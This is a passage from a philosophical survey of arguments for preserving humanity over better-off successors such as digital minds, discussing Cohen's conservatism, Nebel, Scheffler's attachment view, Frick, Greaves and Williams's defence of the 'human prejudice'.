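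Cohen gives two reasons for preserving human beings: they have a certain value, and they are us. A visitor from another planet or humanity's successors could recognise that value. Only humans have the second reason, though their successors could give the same kind of reason for preserving themselves.

It is unclear how far a thing's particular value depends on our relation to it. The blog post reports a suggestion that people feel no urge to cherish valuable things too far away ever to affect them, and would feel no regret if God replaced those things with better ones. Perhaps, then, a thing's connection to us matters, rather than its mere existence. But the post also gives the hypothetical example of a lake that has lain frozen in Antarctica for thousands of years. Irradiating its unknown organisms to make them more interesting sounds repugnant, even though nobody has had any connection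 with them.

This kind of conservatism does not imply that humans were the best beings the Earth could have had. According to the post, Cohen would probably not object to a history in which something better had existed from the start. If a happier species had evolved in our place, particular value would give us no reason to consider that history worse than our own.

### Why injustice is not worth keeping

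Cohen applies his conservatism only to matters other than justice. He was a luck egalitarian, meaning he thought it unjust for some people to be worse off than others because of bad luck rather than their own choices. He rejected political Conservatism because he thought it conserved this kind of injustice. So he could want All Souls to keep its traditions and also society to redistribute wealth.

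McPherson doubts that Cohen can keep the two subjects apart, since trying to remove the effects of luck looks like a refusal to accept the given. Cohen could reply that we have reason to accept only some given things, and that injustice is not valuable.

Workshop participants discussed how we should regard valuable things with unjust origins. We can be glad now that the pyramids exist, although nobody should have tolerated the slave labour that built them. Similarly, a conservative can want human communities to continue without wanting to preserve their injustices. Cohen's exclusion of injustice also limits what humans may do to stay at the centre of things. If favouring humans over digital minds with equal moral status is unjust, his conservatism does not support laws that do so.

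Bader asks why the bias should apply only to good things. If existing good things count for more than their value, existing bad things might count for more than their badness. Something worth −5 with an extra weight of −2 would then count as −7, so we should replace it with something new worth −6. A series of such replacements would make the world steadily worse. Cohen does not discuss this, so his defenders need to supply a reason for treating good and bad things differently.

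### Nebel's objections

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, calls Cohen's view existential conservatism. On this view, if an existing thing has final value, we have reason to preserve it even when something of equal or greater value could replace it. Nebel agrees that we should care about valuable things and not only about their value, but denies that conservatism follows. Suppose you own one of Princess Diana's dresses and lose it while acquiring another that is valuable for the same reason and to the same degree. You can value such dresses for their own sake without having much reason to regret the exchange. So Cohen still has to explain why we should regret the loss of a valuable thing, and not only the loss of its value.

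Existential conservatism also seems to apply to too many things. Sandcastles and chalk drawings can have final value, but we have no reason to make them last for ever. One explanation is that permanence would make a sandcastle less valuable. But if that is why we let it go, we seem to care mainly about its value, which is the attitude Cohen criticises. Nebel thinks we would have no conservative reason to preserve it even if permanence left its value unchanged.

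Sensory pleasures are another counterexample. A pleasant sensation is good in itself, but nobody should hold on to one when a slightly better sensation could replace it. Here the attitude that Cohen rejects seems appropriate. A hedonist might add that it is also the right attitude to lives, if their value comes from the pleasure in them.

Nebel's last objection concerns things we have lost but could restore. Suppose scholars discover a book that passes for the lost second part of Aristotle's *Poetics* but is really by the medieval philosopher Averroes. If we could exchange it for Aristotle's original, existential conservatism would give us a reason to keep the fake and no reason to recover the original. Similarly, if All Souls had just turned itself into a Christian rock label, existential conservatism would give us a reason to keep whatever was valuable about the label and no reason to change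 it back.

Quigley notes that Cohen accepted this consequence but thought it a shortcoming. It would be awkward for anyone hoping to defend humanity on Cohen's grounds, because if successors had just replaced humanity and someone could bring humanity back by removing them, existential conservatism would support keeping the successors.

Attitudinal conservatism, which Nebel attributes to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, is the view that we have reason to preserve valuable things that we actually value. It deals better with restoration, because people can remain attached to what they have lost. Nebel mainly objects that it covers too little. Someone who doesn't care for opera still has some reason not to let it disappear, and we would have reason to protect a great ecosystem even if nobody appreciated it.

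### Nebel's alternative

Nebel thinks the mistake Cohen detected is about what value is. If one 3-gram object replaces another, no mass is lost. On a view Nebel associates with the philosopher G. E. Moore, goodness works in much the same way, and it occurs in people's lives, among other places. On this view, replacing one life with an equally good one loses no goodness.

Nebel replaces this picture with two other kinds of value. A thing has status-value if it is worth caring about for its own sake, as people are. A thing has a good if events can go better or worse for it. A thing can have a good without having status-value. For example, things could go well or badly for the Nazi Party, but it wasn't worth caring about for its own sake.

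According to object-affecting conservatism, if a thing has status-value, we have reason to preserve it when, and because, preservation is good for it. On this view, we should regret losing the thing itself as well as its value, because its destruction is bad for it and a replacement does nothing to make up for that. A pleasure has no good of its own and matters only for the sake of whoever feels it, so we can exchange it for a better one. A chalk drawing need not benefit from lasting for ever, though it may be bad for the drawing if someone rubs it out before the artist meant it to fade.

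The theory also explains why preserving something differs from creating it. Nebel relies on the common view that existing can't be better for anyone than never existing, because if someone never existed there would be nobody for whom that was worse. But dying early can be worse for an existing person than living longer, because their life as a whole goes less well. So concern for a thing's good gives us a reason to keep it but no reason to create another. Nebel's view is therefore related to the person-affecting view, but extends to other things that have a good.

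Quigley doubts that the theory solves the problem of restoration. Nebel's examples compare a valuable original with an inferior substitute, so any theory would favour the original. If a replacement is equally worth caring about, destroying it would be bad for it, while the harm to the original has already happened.

*Warrants to conserve* (2021) offers a simpler explanation. It finds four answers in Cohen to the question of why we should not sacrifice existing valuable things, rejects three and develops the fourth, which is that certain ordinary properties of a thing, or the value that depends on them, directly make it worth conserving. This avoids the question of whether a painting or a college has a good of its own. But to apply the account to humanity, we would have to know which of humanity's properties make it worth conserving.

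### The problem of future people

Most of the people in a human-centred future do not exist yet. In the two-futures example, the later humans are merely possible, as the successors are. The people alive at the time will die in either case, and nobody kills them to make room. So it is not obvious what existing thing a conservative would be preserving.

Cohen allows that the bias can cover things that will exist in future. Bader takes him to mean things that will exist whatever we choose. For example, if a cathedral will certainly stand in ten years' time, we already have a reason not to plant a bomb that would later destroy it. But the choice between the two futures determines whether the later humans or the successors will exist, so neither group counts as existing in this sense.

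Bader argues that if we know only that one thing or another will exist, a bias towards existing valuable things no longer concerns any particular thing, and only favours there being something of that kind. This applies to future generations, because large policies affect who is born. Assuming that there will be some humans in the next century, whoever they are, would therefore not help to extend the bias to them.

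The reason to conserve must therefore apply either to people alive now or to humanity and its communities, which can outlast their present members. If it applies only to people alive now, it is a reason not to kill them or take what they need, but not a reason for them to have children. It can support a human-centred future only if it applies to humanity and its communities.

Cohen's version can cover any community that exists and has final value. Nebel's version also requires the community to have a good, and people disagree about which things do. If only sentient beings have a good, object-affecting conservatism does not apply to communities or species. Nebel prefers a broader view, on which ecosystems and friendships also have a good. Bulldozing an ecosystem seems bad for it, and a friendship can go better if it lasts longer. An ecosystem survives even though its organisms die and are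 replaced, so turnover among a community's members need not prevent the community from having a good.

It is harder to say whether a species has a good of its own. An oak tree might benefit from becoming a better specimen of its kind, but that would be good for the tree, not the species. Unlike a college or a religious order, *Homo sapiens* has no purpose that its continued existence would serve. Someone who thinks an ecosystem has a good of its own could say the same of a species, but the case for human communities is stronger. They have their own aims and practices, and many of those practices are meant for later generations.

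Even so, it might not be good for a community to last forever. Nebel thinks we have no reason to prolong a conversation after it has reached its proper end. In our example, the last humans freely choose to have no children, and someone might think that humanity has also reached its proper end. The idea of a proper end is more plausible for a club that has achieved its purpose than for a language or a science, which would stop with work unfinished and no one to continue it.

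If communities have a good of their own, people may have a reason to create children for the community's sake, though not for the children's. This may look like using the children to maintain the community. A defender can reply that parents who want to pass on a language usually also care about their children for the children's own sake.

The bias would also protect successors as soon as they existed. Suppose something is worth 5, its replacement would be worth 6, and each gets an extra weight of 2 while it exists. Before the exchange, the comparison is 7 to 6, so we should keep what we have. Once the replacement exists, it counts as 8, and Bader points out that we should then be glad, or at least not sorry, that we made the exchange. A conservative who opposed the creation of successors might have to defend them a century later. Bader concludes that adding extra value to existing things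 is the wrong way to express Cohen's idea, and suggests treating existing things as having a status that we must respect.

### How strong the reason is

Cohen declines to say how much weight the bias should have. Harry Brighouse's post *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007) quotes Cohen's remark that philosophers care more about a cake's ingredients than about their proportions. Brighouse objects that the relative importance of different values is also a philosophical question. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Thomas Hurka suggests that philosophers can rule out a cake that is 99% sugar but may be no better than anyone else at exact comparisons.

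We can illustrate the scale of the bias by treating it as a multiplier on the welfare of the human future, though this is not Cohen's own model. As with partiality towards humans, the multiplier would have to exceed 11.25 for the human future to rank higher. Quigley also discusses a multiplier, and gives 1.2 as an example of a conservative bias and 3 as an example of one too extreme to defend.

A multiplier of 1.2 would still change the outcome when the successors' advantage was small. Each human life at 80 would count as 96, so humans would keep the resources against successors with a welfare of 81. The human future would also be favoured over 10^13 successors with a welfare of 9, with a weighted total of 9.6 × 10^13 against their 9 × 10^13. But if the successors' welfare is 90, a multiplier of 1.2 favours the human future only when there are fewer than about 10.7 billion successors in each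 century. A multiplier of 3 raises that limit to about 27 billion, still far short of the 100 billion in the example.

How we model a limited bias determines whether it becomes negligible as the stakes grow. If both futures lasted ten times as long, the multiplier needed would still be 11.25. It would have to rise if there were more successors in each century or if their lives were better. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, a given amount of energy sustains 120 times as much digital life as human life. If both kinds of life were equally good, the multiplier would have to exceed 120 to justify leaving that energy to humans.

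Multiplying the whole human future is also generous to humanity, because later humans do not exist yet. Suppose we multiply only the welfare of the 10 billion humans in a single century, which is 8 × 10^11. Tripling it would add 1.6 × 10^12, about 0.2% of the gap between the two futures. The human future then fares worse the longer the futures last, because the bonus stays the same while the gap grows.

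A conservative could avoid these calculations by denying that the bias is a quantity. Quigley considers the possibility that it instead keeps us from comparing what we have with the alternatives unless things get bad enough. People who accepted humanity as given in this way would never add up the successors' welfare. Quigley thinks this is often a good way to live, but not when it would mean passing up a very large improvement.

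If we instead adopt Bader's suggestion that existing things have a status we must respect, we might conclude that it is wrong to destroy humanity however much welfare that would produce. But the last humans in our example only decline to have children, so a rule against destruction would not apply to them. Cohen thinks conservatism sometimes requires us to preserve a thing as well as not destroy it, and such a duty could apply to the last humans. That duty would have to be very strong to outweigh a gain of 8.2 × 10^14, and Cohen always allowed that a large enough gain could justify a replacement.

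## The case from attachment to humanity

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from what people already care about, whereas Cohen's conservatism starts from the value of existing things, whether or not anyone cares about them. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argues that most of us have strong reasons to want humanity to survive and flourish, and that these reasons come mainly from our present attachments. He does not deny that we may also have moral duties concerning future people, but he thinks philosophers have focused too much on those duties.

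### What attachment involves

In *The Afterlife* (2012), Scheffler distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. Someone can believe that Portuguese folk music is valuable and never think about it. On Scheffler's account, people who value the music are also liable to feel emotions about it, such as sadness if it dies out, and they feel that these emotions are appropriate. They treat facts about the music as reasons to act, for instance by teaching it to their children.

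Valuing in this sense involves attachment to particular things. People have reasons to help their friends that don't apply to strangers, and reasons to look after a family rug that don't apply to other antique rugs. They can still accept that a stranger matters as much as a friend. So someone attached to humanity need not think that humans are better than their successors would be.

In a 2015 lecture at the University of Oxford, Scheffler added that attachment requires acquaintance. Nobody can be acquainted with something that has never existed, so nobody can value friends they have not yet made, or unwritten novels, in the way they value the ones they have. He concludes that everyone who values anything shares to some extent Cohen's bias towards existing things. He also thinks the bias can't be irrational, because there is no alternative to it. We could try to give up all our attachments,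 but we could not spread them evenly over the past and the future.

This explains why we can't be attached to humanity's successors before they exist, though it doesn't follow that our attachments should decide whether they exist. A judge can't love strangers as much as her own children, but that should not affect her verdicts.

### Four kinds of reason

To bring out how much humanity's survival matters to us, Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He thinks few people would be indifferent, even though they would not live to see it. He also thinks few would decide whether to welcome the collision by weighing the suffering that would end against the happiness that would be lost.

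This case is hard to interpret because it is so violent. As Mogensen points out, billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, and the key difference seems to be whether others survive them. Scheffler also discusses a better test, P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile and humanity slowly ages towards extinction. He thinks most people would find this prospect unbearably depressing, and that much of what they do would no longer seem worthwhile to them. These are conjectures about how people would react, and Scheffler claims to speak only for himself and for those who share his attitudes.

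*Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?* (Meijers and Wolters, 2020) sets out the four kinds of reason Scheffler uses to explain the reactions. Reasons of interest arise because many activities get their value from a future that extends beyond our own lives. A cure for cancer may be decades away, and most of its benefits would go to people not yet born. If humanity were about to end, cancer research would lose most of its point, and researchers would have less valuable lives.

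Reasons of love come from an attachment to humanity itself. Scheffler quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought it would be a great shame if "this great biological and spiritual adventure" did not continue. Bennett called this a personal and unprincipled preference. He wanted there to be descendants of his own species, not just animals that met some biological or psychological description.

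Reasons of valuation concern the other things we value, most of which need people to carry them on. Scheffler writes that "the future of humanity is the future of value". Without people there would be no beautiful singing, family celebrations or hilarious jokes, and nobody to value anything.

Reasons of reciprocity arise because we and future generations depend on each other. A scientist who keeps careful records helps later scientists, who make the record-keeping worthwhile by using the results. Future people can't affect the past, but much of what we do would have less value if they never existed. Meijers and Wolters find it unclear how this dependence gives us a non-moral reason.

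They suggest that love is the most fundamental of the four, because people would not devote themselves to projects that outlast them if they did not already care what happens after they die. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, similarly argues that humanity's fate should matter so much to us because of our attachment to it, rather than our contribution to its future. It is less certain that most people love humanity. *On the love for humanity and future generations* (2025) defends a qualified version of this claim, arguing that our reactions to a series of possible futures reveal a direct concern for humanity's survival.

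### From present attachments to future people

Scheffler's conservative disposition applies directly only to things that exist or have existed, yet he uses it to support concern for people who do not exist yet. Valuing a language, for example, involves seeing reason to preserve it. A language lasts only as long as people speak it, so someone who values it has reason to want it to have speakers in the next century, and to want them to have the time and freedom to write poems in it. Similarly, people who are attached to humanity have reason to want later generations to exist and do well, although they are not attached to any particular future person.

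This helps with the problem that Cohen's conservatism faced over future people, because humanity already exists and people can be attached to it now.

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace thinks we love humanity in an enriched sense, as a species that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings over its history. It is hard to see why anyone would love a species defined only by its biology. Loving humanity in the enriched sense leads us to care about future generations, but Wallace argues that it doesn't give us reasons to be concerned directly about the fate of individual future people.

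So love of humanity may depend little on how many people there are. Someone who loves humanity might value a century with 1 billion flourishing humans as much as one with 10 billion, though the total view ranks the smaller population far lower. Love of humanity could even conflict with the interests of most people. Wallace mentions Nietzsche's worry that conditions that meet everyone's basic needs might be bad for cultural achievement. If they are, someone who cared only about enriched humanity might prefer a future in which most people were worse off. Scheffler's reasons therefore can't replace concern for the welfare of future people.

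### Scheffler's later work on time

Scheffler has since extended the idea of attachment from humanity's future to individual lives. In *One Life to Lead* (2025), he develops an "attachment-sensitive" conception of what it is to lead a human life. He spends much of the book arguing against Derek Parfit's temporal neutrality, the view that a pleasure or pain matters no more or less because of when it occurs. Marginal Revolution's *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler’s stance on time neutrality* (2025) gives one of his examples, in which an author who will write six good books in a lifetime may care how many of them are still to come. *All in good time* (2026), a commentary on the book, also rejects temporal neutrality but suggests there are more fundamental reasons to do so than those that come from our relationships.

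Caring less about later times gives no reason to prefer the human future to the successor future, because both cover the same 100 centuries. Our existing attachment to humanity might favour the human future, as Scheffler argued in 2018.

In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* (2025), Scheffler emphasises motivation more. A sense of moral obligation may not move enough people to deal with climate change or nuclear weapons, and other reasons for caring about our successors can reinforce it. This makes his view look less like a rival to impartial concern, at least where both favour the same policies.

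### Frick's two arguments

In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) contrasts two arguments that we have a moral reason to ensure that humanity survives. According to the Argument from Additional Lives, the longer humanity survives, the more happy lives there will be, by which Frick means lives worth living, and we have reason to increase their number, other things being equal. In the two-futures example, this argument favours the successors, because there are more of them.

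Frick rejects this argument because he accepts the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a person whose welfare is within a certain range makes the world neither better nor worse. John Broome objects that such neutrality is greedy, meaning that a supposedly neutral addition can cancel real gains and losses. Mogensen's defence of the procreation asymmetry showed how adding a happy person could cancel a loss, but such an addition can also cancel a gain.

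Suppose the world contains one person, at welfare level 4, and that both 1 and 4 are in the neutral range. We could raise this person to 6 and add a second person at 1. That would be worse than having both people at 4, where welfare is equal and the total is higher. But having both at 4 only adds a neutral person to the original world, so it is no better than the original. Having people at 6 and 1 therefore can't be better than the original either, even though the first person gains 2 and adding the second was meant to be neutral.

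Frick replies that the intuition is most plausible if neutral additions leave the two worlds on a par. Parity, a relation proposed by the philosopher Ruth Chang, differs from being better, worse or exactly as good. In Parfit's example, neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, and one more good paper by Einstein would not have changed that. If worlds can also be on a par, it is unsurprising that a small gain can fail to make one better than another.

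It is harder to accept that adding a person can cancel out a large gain to someone else. If the neutral range has no upper limit, raising the first person from 4 to 40 while adding someone at 1 need not be an improvement, because the total is lower than if the first person stayed at 4 and someone were added at 50, which would only be a neutral addition. But Frick does not need to claim that populations of different sizes are always on a par, because the Argument from Additional Lives fails if adding worthwhile lives is neutral in a wide range of cases. Broome doesn't endorse the argument either. He thinks there is a single neutral level but doesn't know where it lies, so he can't be sure whether the absence of future people would make the world worse or better, though he inclines towards worse.

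Frick prefers the Argument from the Final Value of Humanity. If humanity has final value, the right response is to sustain it, not to create as many valuable lives as possible. People who value a language want it to survive but don't usually think the world would be better with thousands of newly invented ones. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard suggested to Frick that this response suits things that can last, which we cherish, but not fleeting things such as concerts and sensations, which we savour. Her distinction answers Nebel's objection that conservatives would have to hold on to pleasures.

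Frick's argument gives reasons even to people who feel nothing for humanity, so it avoids Nebel's complaint that attitudinal conservatism covers too little. Scheffler also recognises such "attachment-independent" reasons. Meijers and Wolters describe these as weaker than his other reasons, and say they seem to commit him to a simple axiology in which a world where humans flourish is better than a world without them.

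### How much humanity's value could weigh

Frick does not say how strong the reason to preserve humanity is, or exactly what it requires. James Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that no plausible answer is available to any view on which humanity's survival has value in addition to the welfare of the people in it. His argument covers Frick's view and Scheffler's attachment-independent reasons, but he sets aside the reasons that depend on attachment.

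Suppose 1,000 more people will live if humanity survives (Fanciullo imagines indefinitely many). Extinction seems better if each life has a welfare of −1, and so is barely not worth living, but survival seems better if each has a welfare of 1. We can get from the first future to the second by raising one life at a time from −1 to 1. On the view that only welfare counts, survival becomes better than extinction once total welfare is above 0.

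If humanity's survival has additional value, it should be better than extinction when there are 500 good lives and 500 bad ones, for a total of 0. If one of the good lives becomes bad, the total falls to −2. If extinction is then better, the additional value makes a difference only when total welfare is exactly 0, and Fanciullo infers that it must be tiny. If survival is still better, there must be some lower total at which it stops being better, and Fanciullo sees no principled way to say where. Treating the futures as imprecisely equal, a relation much like parity, only changes which cut-off needs explaining, because survival must still become worse than extinction at some point before every life is bad.

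It does not follow that the additional value must be tiny. Suppose humanity's survival is worth 500 whenever total welfare is at least 0, and nothing otherwise. This would change the comparison with extinction only when total welfare is exactly 0, but it could easily change a comparison with successors. A human future with a welfare of 1,000 would count as 1,500 and rank above a successor future worth 1,200. It would still be odd if making one life slightly worse could remove 500 units of value. A defender could let the value shrink gradually as lives got worse, but would then have to say how quickly.

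Fanciullo's complaint about arbitrary weights applies to most theories with more than one value. Most people can't say exactly how much art is worth a given amount of pain, but they don't conclude that art has no value. Even the view that only welfare counts requires judgments about how much pleasure makes up for an hour of agony. Fanciullo concedes that there may be a correct weight that we can't identify. The complaint therefore doesn't refute Frick, but nobody can use Frick's argument to decide between the two futures without supplying a weight.

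### Greaves's objections to Scheffler

In her review of Scheffler's book, Hilary Greaves compares his view with the broadly utilitarian account, on which future generations matter from the point of view of the universe and should therefore matter to us. She objects that Scheffler points out only that they already matter to us. Saying that we love humanity and would be distressed to see it destroyed is close to saying that we care about future generations. Someone who asks why we should care about them could just as well ask why we should love humanity.

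Reasons of interest look more independent, but Greaves thinks they face a dilemma. On one reading they are prudential, and we should want future generations to exist because their existence improves our own lives. It would be "somewhat grotesque" to give prudential reasons much weight when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler rejects that reading and replies that we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they matter to us. Greaves argues that if this interest rests on their mattering to us, reasons of interest add nothing to reasons of love and valuation, and if it rests simply on the fact that future people matter, reasons of interest add nothing to the utilitarian account.

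Greaves also doubts that our lives are more valuable if future generations exist. Perhaps we do better by helping them only if they are going to exist anyway. Wanting to be needed is common, but it may not be healthy, and we might do better to appreciate what is valuable here and now.

*Attachment and Axiology* contrasts Scheffler's approach with the search for a population axiology, and Scheffler has asked why anyone should be moved by an axiology's rankings. Greaves thinks he exaggerates the difference between the two. Utilitarians need not say much about duty. They need only say that a future with flourishing people would be far better and that we have some reason to promote the good. They also don't have to treat sympathy as the only moral motive. Greaves suggests that future generations matter, that decent people recognise this, and that love of humanity follows from it. Reasons of love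 and valuation would then derive from impartial value.

Scheffler can best answer the charge that he only describes our attitudes by saying that valuing something includes believing it is valuable, and that this belief can be wrong. As Meijers and Wolters put it, we have reasons to preserve what we value in so far as we are right to value it. Loving a criminal gang, for example, would not give someone good reason to preserve it. Scheffler still has to explain why humanity is worth loving, and Meijers and Wolters doubt that he can do so without making moral commitments. But he does not have to show that humanity is better than everything else that might exist, just as parents can justify loving their children without showing that those children are better than other people's.

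Someone who doubts that these reasons derive from impartial value can point to the possibility of replacement. If people loved humanity only because happy future people would be good, their love should transfer to successors whose lives would be better. Many people's attachment to humanity does not transfer in this way, just as a parent's love does not transfer to a happier child. Greaves could answer that this is a fact about human psychology, and that we should follow impartial value when it conflicts with attachment. That answer accepts that Scheffler has described a distinct consideration, but denies that it should guide us.

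### What replacement changes

Scheffler argues mainly against indifference to extinction. Nobody comes after the last humans in the infertility case, but other beings do in the successor future, and some of his reasons may apply to them too.

In *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, Crocker (2021) tests this by changing the infertility story. When the youngest humans are in their seventies, aliens crash on Earth and absorb human culture. Crocker thinks the last humans might still regret the end of humanity, but less than if their culture were ending too. In another case, aliens abduct the residents of Calgary and raise their descendants to know nothing about life on Earth. These descendants are human, but Crocker thinks only beneficence and perhaps love would give us reasons to care about them. Crocker concludes that Scheffler's other reasons depend more on culture than on human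 generations. In Crocker's view, whether those reasons could apply to artificial intelligences that carried on our culture depends almost entirely on whether those AIs could be conscious.

We can apply the arguments in this section to two kinds of successors, both with better lives than ours.

| Consideration | Successors who carry on human culture | Successors who ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Additional lives | For replacement if it means more happy lives | For replacement if it means more happy lives |
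| Final value of humanity | Against, though part of the value may survive | Against |
| Interest | Against only where projects are for humans in particular | Against |
| Love | Against | Against |
| Valuation | Against only where successors could not continue what we value | Against |
| Reciprocity | Little either way | Against |

If the successors would be good heirs, Scheffler's case against replacing humanity rests mainly on our love for it. A scientist whose work helped the successors would still have contributed to something, but she would have lost the humanity she loved.

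An argument from love must also assume that humanity would not continue in its successors. Scheffler describes a chain of generations in which each causes the next to exist "in the familiar way", and beings made in a factory would not continue that chain. But Crocker thinks we would also love humans cloned from Egyptian mummies, so the familiar way may not be essential. Successors might also count as humanity in Wallace's enriched sense, because they could sustain our cultural meanings without belonging to our species. However, Wallace points out that our achievements in art, science and sport depend on our biological limits. Running a mile in four minutes would mean little to a being that could choose its own top speed. Successors might therefore be unable to continue much of human culture, even if they knew everything about it.

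For the argument to work, love must also give us a reason to keep humanity going, not just to want it to do well while it lasts. People who love an elderly parent don't always want that parent to live as long as possible. Scheffler thinks there is something close to a conceptual connection between valuing something and wanting to preserve it, but this example suggests the connection has exceptions. Defenders of humanity would have to explain why its voluntary end would be unlike a parent's peaceful death, perhaps by arguing that humanity has no natural lifespan.

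When the alternative is an empty world, Scheffler's reasons can simply add to the impartial case for survival. Meijers and Wolters compare them to the non-moral reasons that people in rich countries have to reduce global poverty, which are trivial next to the badness of poverty itself. In the successor case, impartial concern favours replacement, so Scheffler's reasons would also have to be strong enough to outweigh it. A defender could instead claim that attachment permits us to favour humanity, as parents may favour their children, but this would also leave the last humans free to make way for the successors.

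Reasons of interest can weaken the case for replacement even if they don't outweigh the successors' welfare. Shiller's argument assumes that the last humans would lose little, but they would lose a great deal if their life's work stopped mattering. Meijers and Wolters suggest that justice may require us to protect our contemporaries' ability to lead valuable lives, in which case we might owe it to one another to keep humanity going. This objection is strong if the successors would ignore what we have done, but much weaker if they would carry it on.

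People's attachments would also change during a gradual replacement. We can't be attached to artificial successors now, but people who had grown up with artificial friends and raised artificial children would be. On Scheffler's account, those people would have special reasons to care about their artificial children's future as well as humanity's.

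## The case from loyalty to fellow humans

Scheffler's reasons depend on people's attachments, which can change. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought humans also have a reason to side with one another even when they are strangers. If we hear that human beings are inside a burning building, we do whatever we can to rescue them, without first asking what they are like. In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after he died in 2003, Williams argues that "it's a human being" can be a basic moral reason, one that needs no further support.

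### Mattering to ourselves

Williams argues that people can favour humans without believing that humans matter more in the scheme of things, though critics often assume that the preference rests on this belief. In his view, nothing is important or unimportant to the universe, but humans are important to humans, and people who favour them need not claim anything more. Many people have believed that humans have a special cosmic importance. Williams points out that even Luther, who saw humanity as wretched and fallen, thought God was especially concerned with its condition. People who conclude from the size of the universe that humans hardly matter also assume that there is a cosmic scale of importance, and place us near the bottom of it.

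Other critics think the preference needs a better reason than "she's one of us". Peter Singer, who popularised the word "speciesism", thinks killing a human is usually worse than killing another animal because humans are usually persons, beings aware of themselves as existing over time. On this view, a newborn baby is not yet a person, but an intelligent alien or machine could be one. Williams asks why self-awareness should matter morally if being human does not. One answer is that we value self-awareness, but we value humanity too. Another is that a world with self-aware beings in it is simply better, which Williams thinks relies again on the cosmic scale.

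That last step is too quick. In course notes entitled *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, the philosopher Ned Hettinger objects that people who deny that humans matter more are also judging from a human point of view. They can start from the badness of suffering without supposing that the universe cares about it, and Sidgwick's "point of view of the universe" can then be a figure of speech. Neither loyalty to humans, as Williams shows, nor impartial concern needs to rest on a false belief about the cosmos.

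Julian Savulescu argues that the badness of pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, whatever they happen to care about. If reasons depended on what we care about, he says, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that this misrepresents Williams. On Williams's account, people have a reason to do something if sound deliberation could lead them to it from their existing motives, which include loyalties and emotional habits as well as desires. Many indifferent parents could come to care about their children in this way. Grau adds that if some reasons don't depend on our motives, a reason to care about humanity could be one of them. The dispute over whether reasons depend on motives therefore doesn't settle whether loyalty to humans is justified.

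Williams also attacks the idea of an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally, which some utilitarians use to explain impartiality. He thinks even a few seconds of taking in all that suffering would be unbearable, and that anyone guided by it would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would take in happiness too, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect the suffering to outweigh it. Grau answers with Dostoevsky's Alyosha Karamazov, who refuses to create a happy world if doing so requires torturing one child to death. Perhaps no sane and decent person who really felt the world's suffering would be much consoled by its pleasures.

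Grau may be right about what the experience would do to someone, but impartial concern doesn't require anyone to have it. A health official can compare two vaccination programmes without feeling every patient's pain. Likewise, we compared the welfare in the two futures without imagining 10^13 lives from the inside.

### The comparison with racism

If "it's a human being" can be a basic reason, a racist might say the same of "he's white". Williams argues that racism has not usually worked like this. Some racists discriminated without giving a reason, and others, when they had to defend themselves, made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they mistreated. People who favour humans do so openly, and their reason does not seem to rest on claims about what humans can do. It is hard to see, for instance, what human achievements such as literature and cumulative technology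 have to do with our eating some animals but not people.

Savulescu objects that this is an accident of history, since a racist could treat race as a basic reason. With Jonathan Pugh and Guy Kahane, he suggests in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016) that people have never had to justify favouring humans because nobody outside the favoured group has been able to challenge it. As far as we know, only humans can understand the claim that humans come first. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have worked, and that Williams admitted the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans is innocent. This is a fair defence of Williams, but it doesn't answer the objection. A racist whose preference was sincere and basic would still be wrong, so being sincere and basic isn't enough to make a preference acceptable.

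Williams also argues that a man who thinks the only question about women is how men should treat them is already prejudiced, because women can speak for themselves. With other animals, he says, how we should treat them is the only question, because they can't ask for justifications or give them. This is a real difference between racism and favouring humans over animals, but it doesn't help justify favouring humans over artificial successors, who could argue back. Williams recognises this limit, and says that if such beings arrived, anyone who saw only a question about how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

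Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary, because it amounts to being able to interbreed or having certain chromosomes. He imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon, and thinks we would hardly mind. Grau agrees, but says this is because our silicon neighbours would still be human in the ordinary sense of "human", which is much older than genetics. Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau notes that Patrone too doubts that Williams had a purely biological concept in mind.

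To show that the ordinary concept matters to us, Grau borrows the philosopher Cora Diamond's example that we don't eat our dead. A corpse has no sentience or rationality, so those properties can't explain why we treat it differently from other meat. Jeff McMahan, who thinks that how we should treat individuals depends on their own properties, accepts that his view has difficulty justifying such practices. He asks whether this conflict counts against his view or against the practices.

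Diamond's *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* (2018) argues that Singer and McMahan have misunderstood Williams's essay, and connects it with his criticisms of moral theory. Williams complained elsewhere that philosophers often seem to want to reduce the number of thoughts people can have. Someone who shares this complaint will not accept that we must give up the idea of a fellow human being until a theory approves it. But some long-standing ideas deserve to be given up, and we can't identify them just by refusing to theorise.

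Grau's reply about the silicon neighbours also creates a problem for anyone who wants to argue from loyalty against replacement. If beings made of silicon can be human in the sense that matters, artificial successors who had lived among us for generations might be human too, and loyalty would then give us reasons to stand by them.

### The benevolent aliens

Williams ends his essay with a case in which intelligent aliens, who can argue with us, arrive on Earth. If they came to kill us, we would simply defend ourselves, but these aliens are reasonable and kind, and have run peaceful societies far more successfully than we have. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and as many of our cultural peculiarities as necessary.

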